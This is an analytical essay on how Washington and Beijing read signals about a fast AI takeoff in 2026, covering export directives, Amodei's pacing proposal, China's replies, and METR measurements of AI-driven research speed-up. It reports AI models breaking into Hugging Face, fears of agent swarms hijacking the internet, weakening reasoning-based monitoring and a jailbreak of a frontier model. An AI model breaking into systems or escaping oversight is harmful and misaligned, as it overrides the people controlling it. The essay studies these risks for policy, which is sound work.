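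Two of President Trump's AI advisers had different expectations from the labs. *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress* quotes Sriram Krishnan calling the notion of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". According to Transformer, David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, said that winning the race meant "the world runs on the American technology stack". That is a goal about market share, which would matter much less to someone who expected superintelligence within two years.

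*Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress* objects that such officials dismissed only the narrow claim that AGI was about to arrive, then made policy as if AGI were decades away. The complaint is fair, because AGI failing to appear in 2025 would be only weak evidence about whether it will appear by 2028.

The industry was also divided. Krishnan had been a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Transformer finds that the companies and investors that influenced Trump's AI policy were largely different from those that shaped Biden's.

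Officials began to talk differently in April 2026, when Anthropic announced how good its Mythos model was at hacking. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chairman Jerome Powell summoned Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting about the risk, according to the Miami Herald's *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*. Days later, Bessent called Mythos a revolutionary step that would keep America ahead of China (Curtis, *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race*). In an interview later that month, excerpted in *U.S. Treasury Secretary Bessent On A.I* (2026), he predicted that AI would define people's lives across the board in "a year, maybe 18 months". By May he expected similar "step function" gains from Google and OpenAI, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

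Bessent's warnings about China then became starker, although at the end of May he said it was "trailing substantially" (IANS, *China trails US in AI race, says Bessent*). In June he called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On 8 September he said there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won, and that "nothing else would matter" if it pulled away (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

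These quotations are about AI in general. The more extreme version, about a Chinese superintelligence, is Sheehan's paraphrase in the interviews Thompson collected. Bessent also had a domestic reason to sound dramatic. According to 华侨网's *贝森特：如果美国AI输给中国，其他一切都白搭了* (2026), he was answering a question about how to keep building data centers when local communities opposed them. He then gave the technology companies a D-minus for how they had dealt with those communities.

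Bessent clearly accepted one of the believer's three claims, that a lead in AI could be decisive. He also expected large effects soon. But none of these remarks mentions AI improving itself, so they don't show that he expected a fast takeoff.

Company leaders, meanwhile, had become more worried about the danger. In September Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown, partly because AI might soon improve itself without human help. Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed, while Trump resisted, according to Smith's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026). Alexandr Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, also grew more worried. In January 2025 he had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America had to win "the AI War". By late 2026 he was Meta's chief AI officer and found it hard to imagine people keeping control of "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement",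 as quoted in Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026).

By autumn, Bessent and Trump seemed to have accepted more of what the companies said about the prize than about losing control. In the RAND model, that combination makes a state start a race.

### From deregulation to approving releases

What the government did is better evidence of its beliefs than what Bessent said, and it points to a narrower concern than takeoff.

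The AI Action Plan of July 2025 aimed for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", as Hendrix (2026) notes in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*. But the administration planned to pursue this by removing regulations, building data centers faster, discouraging state AI laws and having government agencies buy more AI. These methods suited a government that doubted a fast takeoff, since they would all be worth doing if AI spread as gradually as electricity did.

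On 2 June 2026, about two months after the Mythos announcement, Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are "covered frontier models". Developers of those models can choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release them to other trusted partners. Most of the rest concerns fixing software vulnerabilities, hiring security specialists and prosecuting hackers. The order never mentions AGI, self-improvement or loss of control. Because it focuses on cyberattacks, a government could have issued it even if it thought an intelligence explosion was nonsense.

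The order also states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. According to Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have required licenses without a new law or some existing legal power, and the order invoked neither.

Ten days later the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive telling Anthropic to suspend access to its two best models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic said it had to disable both models for every customer to comply, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Customers got them back on 1 July.

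Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, apparently triggered the directive. Officials feared the jailbreak would give unapproved users access to Fable's hacking abilities. An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Better-protected computers help against hackers but would do nothing to slow an intelligence explosion, which suggests that officials mainly feared hacking. An official who feared a takeoff would also have worried more about how Anthropic's researchers were using the models than about how its customers were. The ban on access for foreign staff may have slowed some research, but most of the staff could carry on. Transformer adds that the government's motive is hard to judge because of its bad relationship with Anthropic.

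Two weeks later, on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 at the government's request only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news", and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI said it did not believe this kind of process "should become the long-term default", as quoted in RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, concludes from the episode that the government had not singled out Anthropic. The limited release also fits the June order, which provides for officials to help choose early users so that those users can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, so it is no better evidence of belief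 in takeoff than the order itself.

The main uncertainty is the framework that the administration reportedly completed in August but has not published. Conner (2026) writes in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders don't know which models it covers. Allen (2026) reports in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing to enforce its request for information about the framework. If the framework tests how well a model can do AI research, the government takes self-improvement more seriously than its public actions suggest.

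### An official word that reveals nothing

On 29 September Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". His science adviser got 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) describes the new label as an effort to change how the public sees AI.

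The order applies the term superintelligence to every AI system, including the ones agencies already have, so the term doesn't show that American officials expect superintelligence in the usual sense. According to Hendrix, Trump was discussing a new website for looking up government information when he said that "whoever wins Super Intelligence wins" and that there would probably be no second place. Giella quotes him as saying in December that the technology "might be too super" and calling for a little care, but he was hardly making a forecast.

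### Who controls a frontier model

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that control over these models is divided. In early 2026 Anthropic tried to negotiate terms for the military's use of its models on classified systems, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld that designation in September, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. A court in California had already ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation.

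The company can therefore shape how its model behaves and try to set terms for its use, while the government can punish it for doing so and restrict its customers. A foreign government that wanted a promise about American AI would need to know whether the company or the US government could keep it, and that changed several times in 2026.

### Chinese labs under a state that rewards deployment

China has a similar gap. DeepSeek, Alibaba and others say they want AGI, while the state sets targets for the use of AI in industry and services. Writing in *People's Daily*, China's top economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Sheehan told Transformer that the party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years from now.

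Some Chinese researchers are thinking well beyond that. Thompson reports that they are publishing more papers on "L5" AI, which could govern its own improvement without human intervention. But Chinese companies have much less money to act on such ideas. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion from its funding rounds and stock market listing, whereas Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

Chinese companies also have more reason to hide how their expectations differ from their government's. An American chief executive can publicly tell the president that he is wrong about AGI, but a Chinese founder who needs chips, licenses or state investment is better off describing AGI research as part of AI Plus. This makes it harder for outsiders, and probably for Beijing too, to tell what Chinese companies believe.

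### Mistaking the company for the state

A rival that hears American companies predict superintelligence may conclude that Washington is planning for it. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the American government expects superintelligence. American labs make such predictions whatever officials think, so suppose they would do so 95 percent of the time if the government expected superintelligence and 90 percent of the time if it didn't. Their predictions should then raise Beijing's estimate only to 31 percent. But if Beijing treats them as official statements, which the government would make 60 percent of the time if it expected superintelligence and 10 percent of the time if it didn't, its estimate will rise to 72 percent.

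The Chinese military's reading of AlphaGo and Sacks's reaction to DeepSeek's R1 both show some of this confusion. Neither shows a government wrongly attributing a belief in takeoff to its rival, so that possibility remains conjecture.

The June directive shows that outsiders can also easily misread a government's purpose. Because it took the form of an export control, many people saw it as an attempt to keep the technology for Americans. In Transformer's view, the government wanted to block the model for everyone and knew that a ban on foreign users would do so.

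But Chinese commentators don't always take American statements at face value. 凤凰网's *美财长贝森特：中国AI一旦领先美军费再多也没用* (2026), a commentary on Bessent's September remarks, interprets them as a sign of anxiety in Washington and as aimed primarily at Americans who were blocking data centers.

### A believing lab under a doubting government

If officials doubt that AI can take off, they have little reason to supervise a company that is trying to make it happen. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day in office, and in December 2025 he directed the Justice Department to fight state AI laws. Anthropic then built Mythos, and its own announcement in April set off the federal response. So a lab that believed in takeoff reached a dangerous capability with little federal oversight. It also disclosed the capability and restricted access to the model, which a company in more of a hurry might not have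 done.

The June order would leave much of a takeoff unsupervised because it gives officials access to a model only for the 30 days before its planned release. Suppose a company starts using a model as capable as its researchers in January, keeps it for internal research, and plans to release it in July. Officials might first see it in June. On the timetable of *AI 2027*, most of the takeoff would be over by then. If the company never planned to release the model, the 30 days would never begin. Developers can ask under the order whether a model still under development is covered, but coverage depends on hacking ability, so a model that was excellent at AI research and mediocre at hacking might not qualify.

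No company is known to have used the order this way, and the unpublished framework may close the gap. But companies have asked for more supervision than they were getting. Anthropic has argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, and Amodei's proposal for a slowdown included ways to police AI companies. A company that expects a takeoff may want a regulator because it can't trust its competitors to slow down, but a government that doubts a takeoff is coming will see no need to provide one.

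### A government that changes its mind late

Officials who dismiss a danger don't prepare laws, tests or staff to deal with it. If they then suddenly change their minds, they have to rely on whatever powers they already have. The Trump administration did this over the danger of hacking. It had opposed AI regulation, but about two months after the Mythos announcement it forced two models off the market, only ten days after disclaiming any licensing requirement. Transformer objects that the administration acted without a formal testing process or agreed thresholds, and used export-control law for a purpose the law was not designed for. The Center for American Progress, though very critical, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

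PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that the suddenness of the restrictions led some people in the industry to wish for Biden-style regulation. RANE warned that the restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. They could also lead companies to say less about what their models can do, since Anthropic lost access to its own market after publicizing Mythos's abilities. OpenAI, however, showed the government GPT-5.6 before launching it, because it had just seen what happened to a company that refused an official request to hold back a release.

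The 2026 measures concerned hacking and lasted weeks, so it is conjecture whether a government would act as abruptly over self-improvement, though it would probably have more reason to. If officials suddenly came to believe that a company was months from a decisive lead, they might go beyond restricting its sales and take over its data centers or restrict its staff. Stalin acted just as abruptly with Soviet laboratories and factories after Hiroshima.

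A rival would then have to guess whether the government had taken over the project to stop it or to win with it. In the earlier sabotage example, a single test result was enough to make a doubter attack. A sudden takeover might be equally strong evidence that a decisive lead was near, so a government that took control for safety could provoke sabotage, even though its earlier indifference had not.

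Beijing could probably take control of its AI companies faster than Washington could. It already licenses chatbots, and its companies are used to official direction, so it would not have to search for a suitable law or wait for the courts. Americans might learn that China's leaders had changed their minds only when those leaders began moving DeepSeek's researchers and Alibaba's chips into a single project.

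## How China received American warnings in autumn 2026

In September 2026, some of the people building the most advanced American AI warned publicly that companies should not keep developing it at full speed. Beijing replied within days, so the episode is a rough test of what happens when people who expect a fast takeoff tell a rival what they believe. But the warnings came from companies, and President Trump disagreed with them.

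### What the Americans asked for

Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, published the first warning, *An Alien Mind*, on 6 September. He wrote that internal results gave him "a strong expectation" that progress could continue at its current speed into recursive self-improvement. He thought no laboratory could responsibly keep scaling up at maximum speed for much longer, because none could align its models with human values or monitor them well enough. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. He also wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority.

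Pachocki gave up little by saying this. In the essay, which does not mention China, he wrote that OpenAI would hold back further scaling "as needed", but also that it was steering its research toward self-improvement because it saw no other way to stay at the frontier. His most awkward admission was that OpenAI could rely less and less on its main monitoring method, reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

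Two days later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that he left the industry and urged other employees to rethink their work.

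Coxon made the clearest personal sacrifice. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before his equity would have vested. Someone who only wanted to talk up Anthropic's value would have waited for the shares. His resignation showed what one researcher believed, but it did not commit any company or government to slowing down.

Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, made the most detailed proposal on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers. If slowing down gave researchers even a year or two more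 before models reached critical levels of capability, he thought they could use the time to make a disaster much less likely.

His plan had three steps. First, each leading company would let outside evaluators, such as METR, work inside it with employee-like access to check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

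Anthropic committed to the first step whatever its competitors did. This is a concession, because evaluators may report things the company would rather keep quiet, but it doesn't by itself slow Anthropic down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favorably without giving anything up. He adds that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that kept every company in its current position would benefit the leader most.

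Trump played down the calls for a slowdown the next day. He said that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*, Associated Press). Chinese officials had good reason to give his words more weight than Amodei's, since only Trump could offer restraint on behalf of the United States.

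### Asking for restraint and a lead

In his essay, Amodei also asked Washington to keep China behind. He called for a ban on selling China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and for a crackdown on smuggling and on remote access to data centers abroad, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026).

The two requests are connected. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) summarizes the argument that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects, because those projects could otherwise overtake them. If the lead were 12 months, American companies could spend 12 extra months on safety before China caught up. If tighter chip controls extended the lead to 24 months, they could spend 24. Amodei therefore sees the controls as a way to gain time for safety, but from Beijing's point of view, China has to fall further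 behind so that Americans have that time.

Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Amodei does not specify which abilities the lead would cover, or how a better model would result in military domination without the factories, minerals and energy that weapons require. Bauschard also thinks a large American lead could look to China like "a closing window". He cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it believed American companies were close to AGI.

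His other objection is that Amodei fears AI will escape human control but assumes it will stay obedient when he discusses China. This is only partly fair. In the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei expects Chinese projects to run the same risks of misaligned AI that American companies are trying to prevent, and he fears Chinese military dominance only if those projects avoid them. Amodei also partly answers the charge that his essay wants both restraint and a lead. He argues that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety without sacrificing the American lead, and Castillo and Chan quote him saying that global pacing "will require cooperation with China".

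The position is consistent, but it gives China little reason to cooperate. A leader that used its whole lead to work on safety would also end up level with its rival, just when it would be most tempted to cut corners. Amodei's second step is therefore safe only if the third succeeds before the lead runs out.

The executive's demand for chip controls also made his warning less convincing, because China would have to give something up and he would not. Suppose Beijing thought there was a 40 percent chance that he was sincere. If 90 percent of sincere executives and 80 percent of insincere ones would have written such an essay, reading it should raise the estimate only to 43 percent. If he had instead offered China something valuable, as perhaps 20 percent of sincere executives and 2 percent of insincere ones would, the estimate would rise to 87 percent.

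### Beijing's replies

Chinese state media had treated the earlier warnings differently. On 10 September the website Guangming Online carried a report from the *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, that three Anthropic researchers feared AI could escape control and destroy humanity within the decade. The passage that David Cowhig (2026) translates on his blog relays the warning without disputing it.

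Three days later the same newspaper attacked Amodei's essay in an editorial. The News International's *China state media slams Anthropic’s AI slowdown call as ‘Cold War’ strategy* (2026) quotes the words "hypocritical and short-sighted" from the Chinese response. When a reporter asked about the essay on 14 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should work together (Castillo and Chan).

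The change in tone suggests that Beijing objected more to the chip controls than to the warning about AI. But the tone may also have changed because an editorial is supposed to argue, unlike a news report, and because the head of a rival company is an easier target than worried researchers. Guo's "fearmongering" may also have referred to fear of China rather than fear of AI, since Amodei had called a Chinese lead a grave danger.

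### Chen Yixin's list of dangers

On 13 September, a day after Amodei's essay came out, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay in a magazine run by the country's internet regulator. InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, reports no sign that anyone coordinated the timing. Chen had probably written most of his essay before he could have read Amodei's, so it is better evidence of what Beijing already feared than of how it reacted to Amodei.

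Chen's essay lists six dangers. The first is that "hostile forces" will use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread rumors and threaten China's political system. The second is hacking, where Chen says Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber mark a new stage in which AI fights AI. The other four are foreign spying and data leaks, foreign technology restrictions, the strain on laws and social order, and the use of AI in war. His example of the last is the American and Israeli conflict with Iran.

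| Danger | American essays | Chen's list |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking with AI | A main fear | Second |
| AI escaping human control | A main fear | Not listed |
| AI speeding up its own development | A main reason to slow down | Not listed |
| Deepfakes and propaganda | Not a main concern | First |
| Military use | Amodei fears Chinese dominance | Sixth |
| Limits on technology exports | Amodei wants tighter ones | Fourth, as a danger in themselves |

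Catherine Thorbecke points out in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Chen does not mention human extinction. But an intelligence chief has professional reasons to put propaganda and spies first, so his list doesn't show that the whole leadership ignores loss of control. Two months earlier, in a July speech quoted by Xinhua, Xi had called for measures against loss of control to be ready in time, along with systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response.

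Chen wants China to be careful, but not to slow down. In Cowhig's translation, he calls AI a new arena of rivalry between major powers and wants China to draw on the whole nation's resources, with an emphasis on applications. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he also recommends a platform to supervise AI security, faster legislation and more research on chips and software. These are largely the policies of a state that expects a long competition.

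### From the White House to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met at the White House later in September. The United States then announced a regular channel for reporting AI incidents and a dialogue on AI, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026). The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" broadly, so the term doesn't mean that the two countries plan to discuss a takeoff. They had also agreed to new AI talks in May, before the September warnings.

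An incident channel could be useful even if the two governments never agree about how fast AI will take off, because neither wants to mistake a runaway model for a deliberate attack. If an American model broke into Chinese computers as OpenAI's had broken into Hugging Face's, Washington could use the channel to explain that it was an accident.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, but he gave no details. China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Xi had already used almost the same phrase in July. Joint guardrails would presumably bind both countries, whereas each can apply the Chinese principle at home as it sees fit.

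Treasury Secretary Bessent described a more specific agreement, that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks included it. Even if both leaders said it, they may have meant different things. For example, an officer who approves 300 targets in a ten-hour shift, with two minutes for each, is involved in the decisions, but it is debatable whether he controls them.

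### Three ways to read the exchange

Beijing may have dismissed the warnings as a trick. The talk of a Cold War script supports this, as does Trump's remark about winning, which made the American calls for restraint look insincere. But China would have condemned a demand for tighter chip controls whether or not it privately shared Amodei's fears, so its public reply is weak evidence of what it believed. Stronger support would have to come from what officials said to each other, such as a leaked assessment that called the danger invented.

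A more hopeful interpretation is that the warnings changed Chinese minds, but it lacks a comparison of what Chinese officials or researchers believed just before and just after them. State media did spread the researchers' fears, and in November *Qiushi* published its sentence about an "intelligence explosion". However, Xi's speech and the first Chinese essays about the Hugging Face break-in date from July, before the warnings. The break-in could explain the later concern just as well as anything Amodei wrote.

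The third possibility is that the two governments agreed only on dangers both already recognized. Hacking and military use appear in both the American essays and Chen's list, and an incident channel and human involvement in military decisions would address them. No known agreement between the governments would limit AI that improves itself. Thorbecke thinks Beijing should cooperate on the threats both sides accept, which would be easier than settling the argument about extinction. No published agreement confirms this reading. If the incident channel covers models that escape during internal testing, for example, the two governments have gone further than Chen's list suggests.

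The third reading fits the public record best, partly because it requires the fewest assumptions about private beliefs. It is also compatible with part of the first reading, since Beijing could reject Amodei's proposal as self-serving and still want to hear about escaped models.

The incident channel may eventually provide better evidence than any of the essays. If Washington used it to report an escape that Beijing had not noticed, it would admit an embarrassing failure and reveal something about what American models can do. Because Washington could invent such a report to frighten Beijing into slowing down, Beijing would want technical details it could check. Beijing's response to those details, especially if it disclosed an incident of its own, would be better evidence of its beliefs than the foreign ministry's answer to a question about Amodei.

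## Measurements of AI progress: will the two beliefs converge?

Governments that distrust each other's warnings can still observe what AI systems do. In autumn 2026, AI companies and outside evaluators published measurements of how well AI does AI research, the evidence most relevant to a fast takeoff. The results support the believer's view more than earlier results did. But a doubter can explain each of them, and none shows whether a lead in AI would be decisive.

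### How long a task AI can finish

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which its researchers introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and give the same tasks to an AI model. They then fit a curve that shows how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which that chance is 50 percent.

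In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. METR (2026) calculated that it doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. The horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in just under two years at the faster rate, and in more than three and a half years at the slower one.

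The trend is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that no variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10 percent. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, an error of a factor of 2.3 changes the date of any milestone by only about four months.

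A bigger problem is that most of these tasks have answers a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can train models on automatically checked answers. An AI that started a takeoff would probably also have to choose good research directions, and people may need months to find out whether a choice was right.

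### How much AI speeds up AI research

A longer time horizon doesn't show that research is going faster. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings for the estimate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of the year.

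If the automated 26 percent of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. With 75 percent automated it would be four times as fast, and with 90 percent, ten times. Most of the gain would therefore come from automating the last tasks, which are probably the hardest. Anthropic has some evidence of progress on these too. On a test of choosing the next step at difficult points in real research, Claude's score rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

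METR also sent a small team to Anthropic for 11 weeks to make an outside estimate. The team examined internal data, interviewed about 15 employees, and concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 times when the data include other companies' models.

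METR tentatively credits AI with about 80 percent of the acceleration. If that means 80 percent of the added speed, Anthropic would be going 1.2 times as fast as before without AI, and AI multiplies that speed by about 1.7. This fits Anthropic's statement in August that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026).

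Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. For example, if each further doubling of speed takes as much progress as Anthropic used to make in two years, then at twice the old speed the next doubling takes a year, the one after it six months, and the one after that three months. If the doubling was a one-time gain, however, Anthropic will go on making two years of progress every year. METR's estimate is consistent with both possibilities.

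OpenAI has published figures on its researchers' ordinary work. Its *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks and was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. In a November report with the same main title, OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, double the 23 percent recorded seven months earlier, in March. The agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing code that serves models to users.

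That is far from METR's 27 hours. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that, at an 80 percent success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal data imply and 41 times as long as Google's imply. It also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations predict. Critics have suggested to Naam that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies, and that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. His comparison is still a good reason not to treat hours on a benchmark as hours of ordinary work.

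### What could hold a takeoff back

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept much of this evidence in their November 2026 essay, the best current statement of the diffusion view. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume this leads to superintelligence. They still expect people and organizations to set the pace of AI's effects, and they want governments to reform institutions and make society more resilient, which they consider the most neglected defense against AI's risks.

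Slow adoption holds back AI much more in hospitals and armies than inside an AI company, which can use its own models as soon as they work. A takeoff that began there would have to be slowed mainly by other limits, such as human attention. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

Another is computing power, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Suppose a research cycle takes 100 days, of which 60 are people's work and 40 are computation. An AI that did the people's part ten times as fast would cut the cycle to 46 days. Even if it did that part instantly, the cycle would take 40 days, so research could go at most 2.5 times as fast without more chips or experiments that need less computation. OpenAI expects bottlenecks to keep overall progress below what its figures for code and experiments suggest. METR found nothing obvious that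 would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of the bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz.

### How the same evidence can widen the gap

Suppose a believer gives a fast takeoff a 50 percent chance and a doubter gives it 5 percent. Both see a finding that they agree is three times as likely if a fast takeoff is coming as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, each multiplies its odds by three. The believer's odds go from 1:1 to 3:1, or 75 percent, and the doubter's from 1:19 to 3:19, or 14 percent. The table shows how their estimates would change after two more independent findings of the same strength.

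| Findings so far | Believer | Doubter | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 5% | 45 points |
| One | 75% | 14% | 61 points |
| Two | 90% | 32% | 58 points |
| Three | 96% | 59% | 38 points |

After two findings that favor a fast takeoff, the governments' estimates are further apart than at the start. The doubter's estimate rises by 9 points after the first finding, another 18 after the second and another 27 after the third, so its policy may barely change for years and then change abruptly. If the doubter is certain that a fast takeoff would be decisive, the second finding takes its estimate past 30 percent, the level at which the laggard in the war model attacks. Evidence against a fast takeoff closes the gap much sooner. One finding three times as likely under a slow takeoff as under a fast one would lower the believer's estimate to 25 percent and the doubter's to just under 2 percent.

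The reports by METR, Anthropic and OpenAI shouldn't count as three independent findings, because they describe similar models doing similar work. The two sides may also disagree about how strong each finding is. Kapoor and colleagues expect rapid progress on checkable tasks whether or not a fast takeoff is coming, so a doubter who agrees with them might consider METR's result only 1.2 times as likely if one is coming as if it isn't. Three independent findings of that strength would raise the doubter's estimate of the chance of a fast takeoff from 5 percent to 8 percent. Progress on open-ended research would be a better test, because the doubter doesn't expect it to be rapid.

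Even people who follow the measurements closely can be unsure how much to change their forecasts. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, after a model scored about 12 hours, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her software forecasts had been much too conservative. The uncertainty around that score ran from 5 to 66 hours. November's figure of 27 hours is close to her January guess, but it comes from different tasks, so it isn't a clean test of that guess.

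Agreement about takeoff could also widen the belief gap. In the earlier example of an 18-point gap, the two governments put the chance that a fast takeoff would bring a decisive lead at 50 and 10 percent. If new evidence convinced both that a fast takeoff was 90 percent likely, their overall estimates would be 45 and 9 percent, and the gap would double to 36 points. Measurements of AI research provide no evidence about whether the leader could disarm a nuclear power.

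### Why rivals can keep disagreeing

Aumann's theorem suggests that rivals could agree without waiting for more evidence if they had a common prior and their estimates were common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each side knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end.

Suppose it is common knowledge that the leader's estimate is 80 percent and the laggard's is 20. Then both know they are in some set of possible situations, and the leader's estimate would be 80 percent in all of them, whatever private information it had. The average probability over the set is therefore also 80 percent. The same reasoning for the laggard gives an average of 20 percent over the same set. But with a common prior, the set has only one average, so the two estimates cannot differ.

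Each side would learn from the other's estimate. Suppose both start out thinking a fast takeoff is 50 percent likely. The leader runs a secret test whose result is four times as likely under a fast takeoff, and moves to 80 percent. The laggard's own secret test points equally strongly the other way, so it moves to 20 percent. Once they exchange estimates, each can work out what the other's test showed. The two results cancel, and both return to 50 percent without having shared any data. But if the laggard had started at 5 percent, the same exchange would return the leader to 50 percent and the laggard to 5.

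Washington and Beijing probably lack a common prior, since their officials have had different ideas of what AI is for over many years. Their estimates aren't common knowledge either, because neither government publishes a probability of a fast takeoff, and a leader's private estimate may differ from an agency's. Even if they exchanged estimates, each would need to trust the other to report honestly, and a state that wants its rival to slow down or relax has a reason to lie.

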